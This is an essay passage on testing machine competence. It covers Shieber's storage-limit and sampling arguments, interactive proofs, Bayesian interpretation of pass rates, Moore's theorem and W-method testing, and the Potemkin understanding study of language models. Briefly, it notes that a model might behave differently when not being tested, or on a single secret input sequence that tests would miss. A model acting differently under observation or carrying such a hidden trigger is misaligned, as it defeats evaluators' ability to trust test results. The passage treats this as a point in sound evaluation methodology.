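Shieber first estimates how many bits the universe can hold, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. According to quantum theory, storing anything in a region smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. Storing one bit in every cube of that width gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The universe is about 15 billion years old and nothing travels faster than light, so Shieber assumes that only a region 15 billion light years across, at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, can affect what happens here and now. Multiplying the two figures gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

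He then works out how long a conversation this store could cover. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about one bit of information, so it roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. On this estimate there are about a thousand plausible texts of ten characters, a million of twenty, and 2ⁿ of *n* characters. The store needs at least one bit for each text, so it is full when 2ⁿ reaches the 10²⁰⁰ bits available. This happens at about 670 characters, the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰.

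At five characters per word, 670 characters make about 140 words, which take about forty seconds to say at 200 words a minute. After that, the machine has no entry for some plausible remarks, even if its entries fill the entire universe.

Because of the logarithm, even enormous errors in the estimate hardly matter. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber allows, the table would still run out after about 800 words, or four minutes. The true capacity is probably much smaller than his first estimate, since work on quantum gravity indicates that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. This lowers the total to about 10¹²⁰ bits, enough for about 80 words. Shieber says the lower limit applies however finely matter can be divided, so it also rules out Block's electron-sized scribes.

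Block's own figures give much the same result. If there are 10¹⁵ sensible sentences at each step, a store with 10²⁰⁰ entries runs out during the fourteenth sentence.

Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time a stored reply takes to travel. In a test lasting 27 seconds, a record more than 27 light-seconds away cannot reach the judge in time. Most of the universe is therefore useless to the machine, and the calculation no longer depends on the universe's age. The paper's supplement calculates the longest test a memorising machine could support under various assumptions. "Maximum density" here means one bit in each of the tiny cubes described above.

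| Storage available to the machine | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Whole universe, maximum density, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, with a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Maximum density, allowing for travel time | 27.1 seconds |
| Surface-area limit, allowing for travel time | 18.1 seconds |
| A machine the size of the Earth, maximum density | 25.2 seconds |
| A machine one mile in radius, maximum density | 23.1 seconds |
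| A machine one mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) sums up the result as "no more than a few seconds". That is a little too strong for the limits from physics alone, which are 18 seconds or more in these calculations. Only the limit for a machine with fairly realistic storage is as low as 5.6 seconds. Under any of these assumptions, no machine could store enough conversations to pass Turing's five-minute test, which would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ entries at Shieber's speaking rate. Shieber concludes that the longest test a memorising machine could pass is too short to count as a Turing test.

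The machine is still logically possible, because the limits come from the laws of physics and a world with different laws might have room for the table. Block therefore still has a counterexample to the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, and Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle.

But an examiner who says that a system reasons because it answered well usually isn't defining reasoning. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, say the same of Turing. In their view, he only needed it to be true in the actual world that a machine thinks if it does well in his game. Possible worlds make a large difference here, though McDermott can't see what it is. A definition has to hold in all of them, while an examiner only has to deal with systems that could exist in this one.

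The physical limit on storage does not by itself rule out a memorising machine, because holding replies to only the questions a judge happens to ask takes very little storage. Shieber therefore combines the limit with a statistical argument that generalises from a random sample of questions to all the questions the judge could have asked.

### A language model and a multiplication table

The same calculation gives a much lower limit for machines that people can build. A language model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁴. At one bit per character, there are about 2⁴⁴ sensible prompts of 44 characters, the length of "What is the capital of the smallest country?" The model therefore cannot store a reply to every sensible prompt if the prompts are much longer than that.

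This limit is probably too high, because it allows only one bit for each reply. With a hundred bits for each, it drops to 37 characters. If the model can use only a quarter of its capacity for storing replies, it drops by another two characters. The figure of one bit per character is also rough. Shieber's supplement also cites an upper estimate of 1.75, which would lower the original limit from 44 characters to 25.

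Extra storage helps very little. If the software around the model gave it access to a hundred billion times as many bits, the limit would rise from 44 to about 80 characters. Leaving gaps in the table does not help much either. A table covering a random half of the sensible prompts could extend to prompts one character longer, and a table covering one in a thousand could extend to prompts ten characters longer.

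In arithmetic we can count the questions exactly. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, which make 8.1 billion pairs if we count 12,345 × 67,890 separately from 67,890 × 12,345. Each product is less than 10¹⁰, so it takes at most 34 bits. The whole table takes about 2.8 × 10¹¹ bits, or 34 gigabytes, which is less than 2 per cent of what the model's parameters can hold. If the model multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly, we could not infer from its size whether it was calculating the answers or looking them up.

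The table grows quickly as the numbers get longer. For six-digit numbers it needs about 3.2 × 10¹³ bits, twice the model's capacity, although it would just about fit if each pair were stored in only one order. For ten-digit numbers it needs 5.4 × 10²¹ bits, more than 300 million times the model's capacity. If the model could multiply ten-digit numbers in general, it would have to be doing something other than looking up the products in a complete table.

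A pupil who multiplies on paper needs to know only the products of single digits and some rules for carrying and adding. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred small multiplications and a lot of adding. Longer numbers take more work, but she doesn't have to remember anything more, so her method is compact, unlike the table.

### Partial tables and shortcuts

Storage limits rule out a complete table, but a machine can still use a partial one. Suppose a machine has memorised the product of every pair of numbers of up to five digits, which takes about 43 gigabytes. It can multiply two ten-digit numbers by cutting each in half, looking up four products, shifting them into place and adding them. It would never make a mistake, yet most of its knowledge of multiplication is stored answers. This is hard to call cheating, because the pupil does the same thing with a smaller table. Both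 reach the answer by steps that carry over to new numbers, so by the working definition both reason about multiplication.

A partial table that stores only common questions and their answers could do well in ordinary use while covering almost none of the possible questions, because people ask the same popular ones again and again. A table for a short published test would be even easier to store. The limit of 44 characters applies to a system that must be ready for any sensible prompt, and Shieber's argument also assumes a judge who is free to ask anything.

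A programmer can also save storage with templates. In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete tree needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A program with a labelled slot needs only one branch, because it can store whatever name the judge gives and insert it into a reply when he asks, even though it has no knowledge of names or people.

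Block had something like this in mind when he suggested a hybrid machine that combined a fairly small number of conversation trees with a "bag of tricks" like those in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. It would only need to talk as well as most people do in a long test, and most people would get bored, lose track or complain. He thought clever tricks could not prevent the combinatorial explosion but might delay it long enough for the machine to imitate human conversation.

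McDermott objects that the argument about a bag of tricks differs from the one about the complete table. The complete table would pass, because by definition it contains a sensible reply to everything, but nobody could build it. People can build a program with a bag of tricks, but somebody has to show that it would pass. In 2013 McDermott could point out that the chatbots in the annual Loebner Prize competition were ridiculously easy to expose, even though the conversations usually lasted only five minutes. He also warned that "tricks" might come to mean programming techniques in general, in which case any program that passed would count as a bag of tricks.

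His distinction still holds, but the poor performance of those chatbots is now a weak argument, because language models converse fluently on almost any subject. The models are too small to contain a complete table, but we cannot tell from their size how far they rely on stored fragments, templates and rules of thumb, or whether these would fail on questions nobody has asked yet.

Shieber says that he has defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, but that some other argument might still succeed. A rule of thumb can be compact and still have little to do with the problem. The horse Clever Hans answered sums without a table of them, by watching for a movement of the questioner's head, which took no more memory for a long sum than for a short one.

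## From a sample of answers to a general competence

Shieber uses an idea from theoretical computer science to generalize from a few answers to the whole range of questions. The idea is that one person can convince another of a claim almost beyond doubt just by answering her questions.

### Proof by question and answer

In an ordinary mathematical proof, one person writes down every step and another checks them. In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a prover's claim by asking him questions, which she chooses partly at random. She has to accept some risk of error, but she can calculate it and make it as small as she likes. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

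Shieber's example is about graphs, which in mathematics are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same pattern of connections, so that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but they are not isomorphic. This is easy to see with six points, but it can be very hard with thousands, and no known fast method is guaranteed to work for every pair of graphs.

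Suppose Peter claims that two huge graphs are not isomorphic, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles the labels on its points, sends Peter the shuffled copy and asks him which graph it came from. If his claim is true, the copy matches only one of them, and with enough computing power he will always answer correctly. If his claim is false, the copy matches both, so he can only guess and will be right half the time.

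One right answer proves little, but a guesser has only a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of answering all *k* rounds correctly, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about 1 in a million for twenty. If the graphs are isomorphic, then however clever Peter is, no method can beat a coin toss.

Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, had already connected interactive proof with Turing's game. In their version of the protocol, the prover claims to have a general method for deciding whether any two graphs are isomorphic. They assume that a prover without such a method can only guess, and conclude that *n* right answers establish the claim with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. That assumption is too strong, because a prover could tell the ring from the two triangles just by looking for a triangle, and would win every round without a general method. Passing the protocol is good evidence that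 two particular graphs differ, but a claim about a general ability needs a test that covers a range of questions.

### Seventy-five right out of a hundred

Shieber explains his own test with a dartboard that is black except for a red region of unknown size. Each dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the board, and three quarters of them land in the red. With a hundred darts, this is very strong evidence that most of the board is red, but with only four it is weak evidence, because at least three would land in the red 31 per cent of the time even if the region covered exactly half the board.

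The board represents all the questions in some range, and the red region represents those the system would answer correctly. Each dart is a question drawn at random. Shieber counts a system as competent if it would correctly answer more than half the questions in the range, and sets the pass mark at 75 per cent of the questions asked. He doesn't demand perfection in either case, since people make mistakes too. A false positive occurs when a system that would correctly answer half the range or less passes the test.

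To see why this rarely happens, suppose a gambler starts with £1 and, before each answer, bets half her money at even odds that the system will be right. Each right answer multiplies her money by 1.5, and each wrong one by 0.5. If the system is right on exactly half the range, the bet is fair, so on average she finishes with £1 however many questions there are. If it is right on less than half, she finishes with less on average.

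If the system gets 75 out of 100, her £1 becomes 1.5⁷⁵ × 0.5²⁵, or about £480,000, and a higher score would give her more. A system that is right on half the range or less can score 75 or more at most once in 480,000 tests, since otherwise these wins alone would bring her average above £1.

The same argument works for a test of any length. A score of 75 per cent multiplies her money by about 1.14 per question, so the chance of a false positive on *k* questions is at most 1 in 1.14ᵏ. Shieber's own bound is looser, at e^(−*k*/16), where e is about 2.718, or about 1 in 1.064ᵏ.

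He gets it from the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the chance that a count falls far below its average. A system that is right on half the range gets μ = *k*/2 questions wrong on average. To pass, it must get no more than *k*/4 wrong, which is a fraction δ = 1/2 below that average. With these values, the Chernoff bound e^(−μδ²/2) equals e^(−*k*/16).

The exact chance is even smaller. If a system is right on half the range, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers to a hundred random questions are equally likely. About 3 in 10 million of these patterns have at least 75 right answers.

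| Number of questions | Shieber's bound on a false positive | Exact chance for a system right on half the range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 48 |
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10²⁷ | about 1 in 10⁵⁸ |

For 300 questions, Shieber's paper gives a bound of 1 in 10¹⁰ instead of about 1 in 10⁸, and adds that we should expect no false positives if all of humanity took the test. The correct bound would allow up to 58 among eight billion people. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) also gives 1 in 10¹⁰. The mistake does not affect his argument, because the exact chance of a false positive is far smaller than either figure.

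The test rarely fails a good system either. A system that is right on 90 per cent of the range would score below 75 out of 100 only about four times in a million. Telling apart systems with more similar accuracy takes more questions. If competence means being right on more than a fraction *l* of the range, and the pass mark is *s*, Shieber's bound becomes e^(−*ck*), with *c* = (*s* − *l*)²/(2(1 − *l*)). If the pass mark stays at 75 per cent but the threshold for competence rises from 50 to 70 per cent, *c* drops from 1/16 to 1/240, and the bound takes about 1,500 questions to reach 1 in 500.

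None of these formulas contains the size of the range, so a hundred random questions are as informative about the far more numerous products of ten-digit numbers as about the billions of products of five-digit numbers. Shieber's argument about storage depends on this. If a language model gets 75 out of 100 random ten-digit products right, it can almost certainly get more than half of all such products right, and a table of even half of them is far too big for the model to store.

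### A run without failures

Being right more than half the time is a low standard for a calculator or an aircraft's control software. To show that a system almost never fails, a tester can calculate how often a less reliable system would answer every question correctly. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of the range, it passes *n* random questions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 straight passes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. Statisticians therefore say that 300 passes and no failures put the failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would do this well less than 5 per cent of the time.

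As a rule of thumb, *n* straight passes show that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It takes about 3,000 passes to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Failures can also be concentrated in one part of the range. Suppose a machine multiplies five-digit numbers correctly except when both end in 0. It would be wrong on 81 million pairs, 1 per cent of the total, and would answer 300 random questions without an error about one time in twenty. If it failed only when both numbers ended in 00, it would do so 97 per cent of the time. A random sample can therefore give a good estimate of how often a system fails and still be likely to miss a rare kind of failure.

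### Where the questions come from

All these figures depend on the examiner drawing the questions at random from a stated range. This is easy for multiplication, where a computer can pick two ten-digit numbers with every pair equally likely, but much harder for conversation. Shieber imagines drawing uniformly from all possible sequences of remarks, which he says may be infinite in number. But nobody can draw uniformly from an infinite list. The chances of drawing each item must add up to 1, and equal chances would add up to more than 1 if each were above zero, or to zero if each were zero.

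The examiner could set a maximum length, but a uniform draw would still be odd. On Shieber's estimate that each extra character doubles the number of plausible texts, about half the texts would have the maximum length, and 99.9 per cent would be within ten characters of it. With a limit of 670 characters, the draw would practically never produce "What is 23 + 34?"

The examiner has to decide how much weight to give each kind of question, and this choice can determine the verdict. Suppose a system is right on 90 per cent of common questions and 10 per cent of unusual ones. If common questions get four fifths of the weight, the system is right on 74 per cent of the range and counts as competent. If unusual questions get four fifths, it is right on 26 per cent and does not count as competent. Two examiners who weight the questions differently could reach opposite verdicts, and both could be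 almost certain and correct.

Benchmarks often have no stated range of problems. GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would correspond to 40 right answers out of 41. If the 41 problems were a random sample from a range, a system that could solve half of that range would do this well only about once in 50 billion tests. But expert mathematicians wrote the problems individually rather than drawing them from a larger list. The score is impressive, but we can't use that calculation to infer which other problems Astra would solve. Someone who expects it to solve similar problems is relying on a judgement about similarity, though that judgement may be good.

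The questions also have to be independent. If they aren't, a long test can provide much less evidence than its length suggests. Suppose an examiner draws ten types of problem at random and writes ten versions of each, and the system always gets either all the versions of a type right or none. To score 75 out of 100, it needs to get eight of the ten types right. A system that can handle half of all types will do this about once in 18 tests, compared with once in 3.5 million if all 100 questions were independent. Shieber notes that a judge in a Turing test will also choose questions based on earlier answers. He says that this can in theory make errors much rarer, but then the simple formula no longer applies.

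The system must not know the questions in advance, and it must behave the same way when nobody is testing it. The marking must also be correct. If a system is right on half the range and a lenient marker accepts half of its wrong answers, it will score about 75 per cent on average. It will then pass roughly half the time, and a longer test won't help, because the extra answers only give a more precise estimate of how often the marker accepts its answers. An examiner can check every arithmetic answer with a calculator, but in a Turing test has only somebody's opinion of whether a reply is sensible.

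### From the chance of passing to the chance of competence

If every premise holds, an incompetent system has at most a 1 in 518 chance of passing. The chance that a system that passed is incompetent may be higher, because it also depends on how common competent systems were to begin with.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 systems are competent and that competent systems practically always pass, so all 100 of them do. If the other 9,900 pass at a rate of 1 in 518, about 19 of them pass. So of the roughly 119 systems that pass, 100 are competent, or about 84 per cent.

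By Bayes' rule, after a system passes, the odds that it is competent are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of a competent system's chance of passing to an incompetent system's. Here the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 518, so the odds after a pass are about 5.2 to 1.

Shieber confuses the two probabilities when he moves from sampling in general to the Turing test. He says his analysis shows that the probability that the agent lacks the capacity is exponentially small, but it only shows that an agent without the capacity has an exponentially small probability of passing. Bradford and Wollowski make the same mistake when they say that the interrogator has determined "with a probability of" 1 − 1/2ⁿ that the prover has the method.

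In Shieber's case the correction makes little practical difference if the test is sound. The 84 per cent comes from a loose bound. With the exact false-positive rate for a hundred questions, the same starting probability of 1 per cent rises to more than 99.99 per cent. Even a starting probability of one in a million would rise to about 78 per cent, and a few more questions would bring it close to 100 per cent.

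People disagree a great deal about the starting probability. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro applies Bayes' rule to whether language models are intelligent, counting both their behaviour and what researchers have found inside them as evidence. He argues that for most of AI's history it was reasonable to presume that a machine had no intelligence, but that the accumulated evidence means this presumption is no longer justified. For a narrow competence such as multiplication, a long enough random test makes this argument almost unnecessary, because it would convince anyone whose starting probability was not too close to zero.

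The weak point is the phrase "if the test is sound". Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that a fault in the test, such as leaked questions, would let an incompetent system pass. Then about 99 of the 9,900 incompetent systems pass along with the 100 competent ones, so a system that passes has only a 50 per cent chance of being competent. Asking a thousand questions instead of a hundred does not change this figure. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10²⁷ can be correct for passing by luck, but nobody is that certain that a test was run properly. An examiner who already has a few hundred good questions should usually put further effort into checking the test rather than lengthening it.

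### The cooked demo

Suppose Victoria publishes a full record of twenty rounds in which Peter always identified the right graph. The record should convince other people much less than the rounds convinced her. For each round, it contains a shuffled graph and the number Peter sent back, which Victoria already knew. Even if the two graphs were isomorphic, anyone could produce such a record by tossing a coin to choose a graph, shuffling it and writing down the result of the toss as Peter's reply.

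Watching the rounds live doesn't solve the problem, because an observer can't tell whether Victoria tossed the coin fairly and kept the result secret. She and Peter might have agreed on all twenty results beforehand. Shieber says interactive proofs are typically nontransferable, meaning they give proof only to the verifier.

Shieber thinks Turing tests are nontransferable too, because a judge could write both halves of a conversation or keep to subjects that the program's developers had prepared. The second trick is known as a cooked demo, and he says it has made many researchers on language software sceptical of published transcripts. He advises anyone who wants to be sure that a demo isn't cooked to act as the verifier themselves.

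A developer can also mislead people without inventing or preparing anything. A system that is right on half the range has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring at least 15 out of 20. If the developer gives it a hundred separate tests of twenty questions, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one score will be that high. The developer could then publish a genuine transcript of that test, but readers would need to know about the other 99 tests to interpret the score.

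A reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that the same could be said of any scientific result, since readers of a journal didn't run the experiment. Shieber agrees and replies that we trust published science partly because false results fail when others repeat the work and faked ones are sometimes discovered. So a published score can still be good evidence, but its strength depends partly on the reputation of whoever ran the test and on other people's freedom to repeat it.

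For questions from a stated range, the developers could partly remedy this by handing over a fixed copy of the system before a public lottery chooses the questions. Outsiders would no longer have to trust the choice of questions, though they would still have to trust that the answers came from that copy.

### Moor's inductive evidence

The philosopher James Moor had argued since 1976 that a Turing test provides good inductive evidence of intelligence but does not define or prove it. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, defended this view again when he saw no serious competitor coming soon. Competitors now exist, and Gilestro cites experiments in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, no different from chance, and a suitably prompted GPT-4.5 did well in the three-player version of the game.

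Moor thinks new evidence can outweigh a pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his example of a machine that turns out to have passed because a person was operating it by remote control. Such a machine could answer a thousand random questions as easily as ten. Its answers would be good evidence that something could answer well, but the examiner would think it was the machine when it was the person.

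Shieber gives a six-line program that needs no accomplice. It takes two Turing tests at once and relays remarks between the judges, as Jones the chess player relayed moves between his grandmasters. Cryptographers call this trick the "mafia fraud", in which an impostor passes an identity check by relaying the questions to the person he is impersonating and the answers back. Two such tests together may provide no evidence about the program, so an examiner has to make sure the system is answering on its own.

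According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moor overlooks a point about probability, because he seems to treat a rigorous test as a single event that the machine passes or fails. This exposes him to Selmer Bringsjord's objection that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck, even in a fairly long conversation with expert judges. The encyclopedia replies that enough long conversations with different experts can make such luck as unlikely as anyone wishes. It adds that Turing never said how much a given level of success should raise our confidence. Working that out with Bayes' rule requires a starting probability as well as the chance of a lucky pass, which Shieber's bound supplies.

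Shieber thinks his approach is better than Moor's because induction goes beyond the evidence. Someone who draws many red marbles from a jar concludes that all the marbles in it are red, whereas an interactive proof gives only a probability. He is right that "more than half are red" is a much safer conclusion than "all are red". But his bound is on the probability of passing the test, and turning it into a probability of competence requires a judgement about how likely competence was before the test. His view is therefore closer to Moor's than he suggests.

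Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects to Moor on different grounds. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If so, she argues, there is no observer-independent fact about intelligence for inductive evidence to support. This may well be a good objection to Moor's reading of Turing, but it doesn't affect the sampling argument when the claim is about competence at a task with checkable answers, because whether a system gets most ten-digit products right doesn't depend on how anyone responds to it.

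In a 1978 reply to Moor, Douglas Stalker questioned the step from good answers to intelligence. He treated it as an inference to the best explanation, and thought a better explanation was that the machine passed the test by following a particular computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explained the pass at least as well. Stalker's explanation hardly competes with Moor's yet, since an intelligent machine might also work by following a procedure. Stalker would have to say which procedure he means and why it would not count as intelligence.

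Sampling can't distinguish between two such explanations if both predict the same answers throughout the range. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the odds don't change, however many questions the examiner asks. Gilestro uses this point against critics who say that language models lack some inner essence of intelligence but can't name any observable difference it would make. Many rival explanations do predict different answers to some questions, and an examiner can test them by including those questions in the range and asking them.

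## Different rules that give the same answers

An examiner can test only the rival explanations she has thought of, and there are always others. Suppose a pupil has answered many addition questions correctly, none involving a number above 56. The pupil's answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that the philosopher Saul Kripke called "quus" in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). If both numbers are below 57, *x* quus *y* is the same as *x* + *y*. Otherwise it is 5. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5 rather than 125.

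Kripke asked what makes it true that a person who has only added small numbers meant addition by "plus" and not quus. An examiner only wants to know how a pupil will answer other questions. She can rule out quus by asking for 68 + 57. If she draws both numbers at random from 0 to 99, a pupil who follows quus will be right about a third of the time, and will get every question right on a ten-question test only about once in 76,000 tests. But a rule that differs from addition only above a million would always pass such a test, and a rule that differs on a single pair of numbers below 100 would nearly always pass.

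The same thing happens with any finite list of answers. The obvious rule for the sequence 2, 4, 6 is 2*n*, which gives 8 next. The rule 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) also starts with 2, 4, 6, because one of the brackets is zero each time, but its fourth term is 14. Multiplying the three brackets by a different number can make the fourth term anything we like. Philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the rule, meaning that more than one rule fits the evidence. A random sample doesn't remove this problem, because many different rules agree with addition on most of the range.

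### Moore's theorem

The mathematician Edward Moore proved a general version of this in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He studied finite-state machines, which are always in one of a limited number of internal states. The current state and the input together determine the machine's output and its next state. A ticket barrier is roughly like this, since a push opens it only after someone has paid.

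Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, though a further experiment could tell the two apart. If the experiment takes a hundred steps, the other machine can copy the original for a hundred steps while counting them, then do something different on the next one. The examiner could add a step to detect this machine, but another that copies the original for a hundred and one steps would still pass.

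But a machine needs extra internal states to keep count, so an examiner who knows the maximum number of states can rule out most of these impostors. Moore showed that, under some further conditions, a finite experiment can then identify the machine. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a practical way to build the tests, now called the W-method. The examiner starts with a specification of the machine she hopes to have. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if the real machine passes every test and has no more states than the specification, it will give the right output for every input sequence. The set of tests is finite and fairly small, even though there are infinitely many input sequences.

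### Testing a combination lock

A simple example is a lock with two buttons, L and R, and a lamp that lights when someone enters the code, L then R. The lock has two states, "ready" and "halfway". In the ready state, L moves the lock to halfway, R leaves it ready, and neither lights the lamp. In the halfway state, either button returns the lock to ready, but only R lights the lamp. The examiner can't see which state the lock is in, but she can reset it to its starting state before each test.

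A W-method test has three parts, which *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes as a formula. The examiner brings the machine to a known state, presses a button, and then enters a short sequence that reveals which state the machine has moved to. On this lock, she reaches the ready state by doing nothing and the halfway state by pressing L. To identify a state, she presses R, which lights the lamp only if the lock was halfway. Trying both buttons in both states gives the tests LR, RR, LLR and LRR. She can drop LR because LRR begins with it, which leaves three tests and eight presses. Across these tests, a correct lock lights the lamp only once, on the second press of LRR.

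Suppose an unknown box with at most two states passes. R leaves the lamp dark at the start but lights it after L, so pressing L must have moved the box to its second state. In every test the last R leaves the lamp dark, so the press before it must have returned the box to the starting state or left it there. The examiner now knows what each button does in each state, and so can predict how the box will respond to a sequence of presses of any length.

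If the box might have a third state, this conclusion no longer follows. A faulty lock could work normally except that pressing R in the ready state puts it into a third state, in which it ignores the next press and then becomes ready again. This lock passes all three tests. But the sequence RLR lights the lamp on a correct lock and not on this one, because it ignores the L.

To allow for one extra state, the examiner has to try every sequence of two presses from each known state instead of every single press. To allow for two, she has to try every sequence of three. The W-method then requires the following numbers of tests for this lock:

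| Extra states allowed | Tests | Button presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 22 |
| 5 | 96 | 736 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 38,912 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 | 71,303,168 |

Each extra state doubles the number of tests, and on a lock with ten buttons it would multiply the number by ten. The size of the specification matters much less. According to the worst-case formula in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), doubling the number of states in the specification makes the set of tests about eight times as long, so the growth is not exponential.

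A better method can reduce the number of tests but can't avoid the exponential growth. Suppose the specification is a box with one state whose lamp never lights. If the real box could have ten extra states, it might be a lock whose lamp lights only after a secret code of eleven presses, with any mistake sending it back to the start. With two buttons, there are 2,048 such codes. Each press can complete only one of them, so the examiner needs at least 2,048 presses to be sure that the lamp will never light. Moore used combination locks as an example, and *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) recounts that Frederick Hennie encountered the same exponential growth in 1964. Vasilevskii and Chow made the tests manageable only when the number of extra states is fixed.

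*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the examiner's uncertainty about the box. The examiner can't get this number from the tests, because a lock with a long enough secret code would pass them all. It has to come from another source, such as the size of the box's memory. Even that may not help much, since a box with just 100 bits of memory can have about 10³⁰ states.

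The method is impractical for a language model. If a model could behave differently on one secret sequence of eleven tokens, each chosen from 50,000, an examiner would have to rule out about 5 × 10⁵¹ sequences, and a random sample would almost certainly miss the exception. A finite battery of tests can rule out every exception only if the rivals are limited to a stated class. For the lock, that class was boxes with no more than a certain number of states.

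### Tests made for people

School examinations are also finite, and people trust them without counting anyone's internal states. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains this trust with an argument much like the one about the lock. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So the teacher only needs questions that expose the mistakes people actually make.

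Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations a human might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. But if language models can have interpretations outside *F*ₕ, a model could answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

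"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly, since a correct definition would normally show understanding in a person. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were right. They then had to judge whether examples of those concepts were genuine, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that the verse did not rhyme as required.

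The potemkin rate is the share of these further questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them. For judging examples, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, because a coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a rate of 1 means no better than chance. The rate for judging was 0.55, which means that the models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples.

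In a separate automated procedure, without human markers, a model that had answered a standard benchmark question wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The rate at which its grades differed from the expected ones, again doubled, was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and errors that the grader misses aren't counted. In their example, a model correctly said that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then rejected this answer, so the error was in the grading.

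A model's error doesn't show that it misunderstood the concept. People who know what a third cousin is can make mistakes with family trees, and someone who can define a Shakespearean sonnet may be unable to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that people would also fail their tasks by giving examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. Each example is persuasive, but we can't work out from them how much of the 0.40 or 0.55 would be left after subtracting the errors that people would make. The definition of potemkin understanding makes this problem worse because a single wrong answer is enough to show that *f* is not *f*\*, and by that standard almost no one understands addition, since almost everyone sometimes adds incorrectly.

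They also consider the objection that a definition is too small a keystone, since a teacher would want to see a pupil apply the quadratic formula a few times as well as state it. They therefore simulated larger keystones by adding correct judgements of examples, and found that this helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Even a model that gets 95 per cent of such questions right would fail this test about 40 per cent of the time.

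Their results show that, for these models, correctly defining a concept was poor evidence of being able to use it. They also conclude that the results invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. That seems too strong, because many benchmarks mostly ask test-takers to apply concepts, not define them. They accept that a model that gets 95 per cent of a random sample of exam questions right should do about as well on other questions from the same source. But it no longer follows that the model will do well on a different kind of task, as a person with that score probably would.

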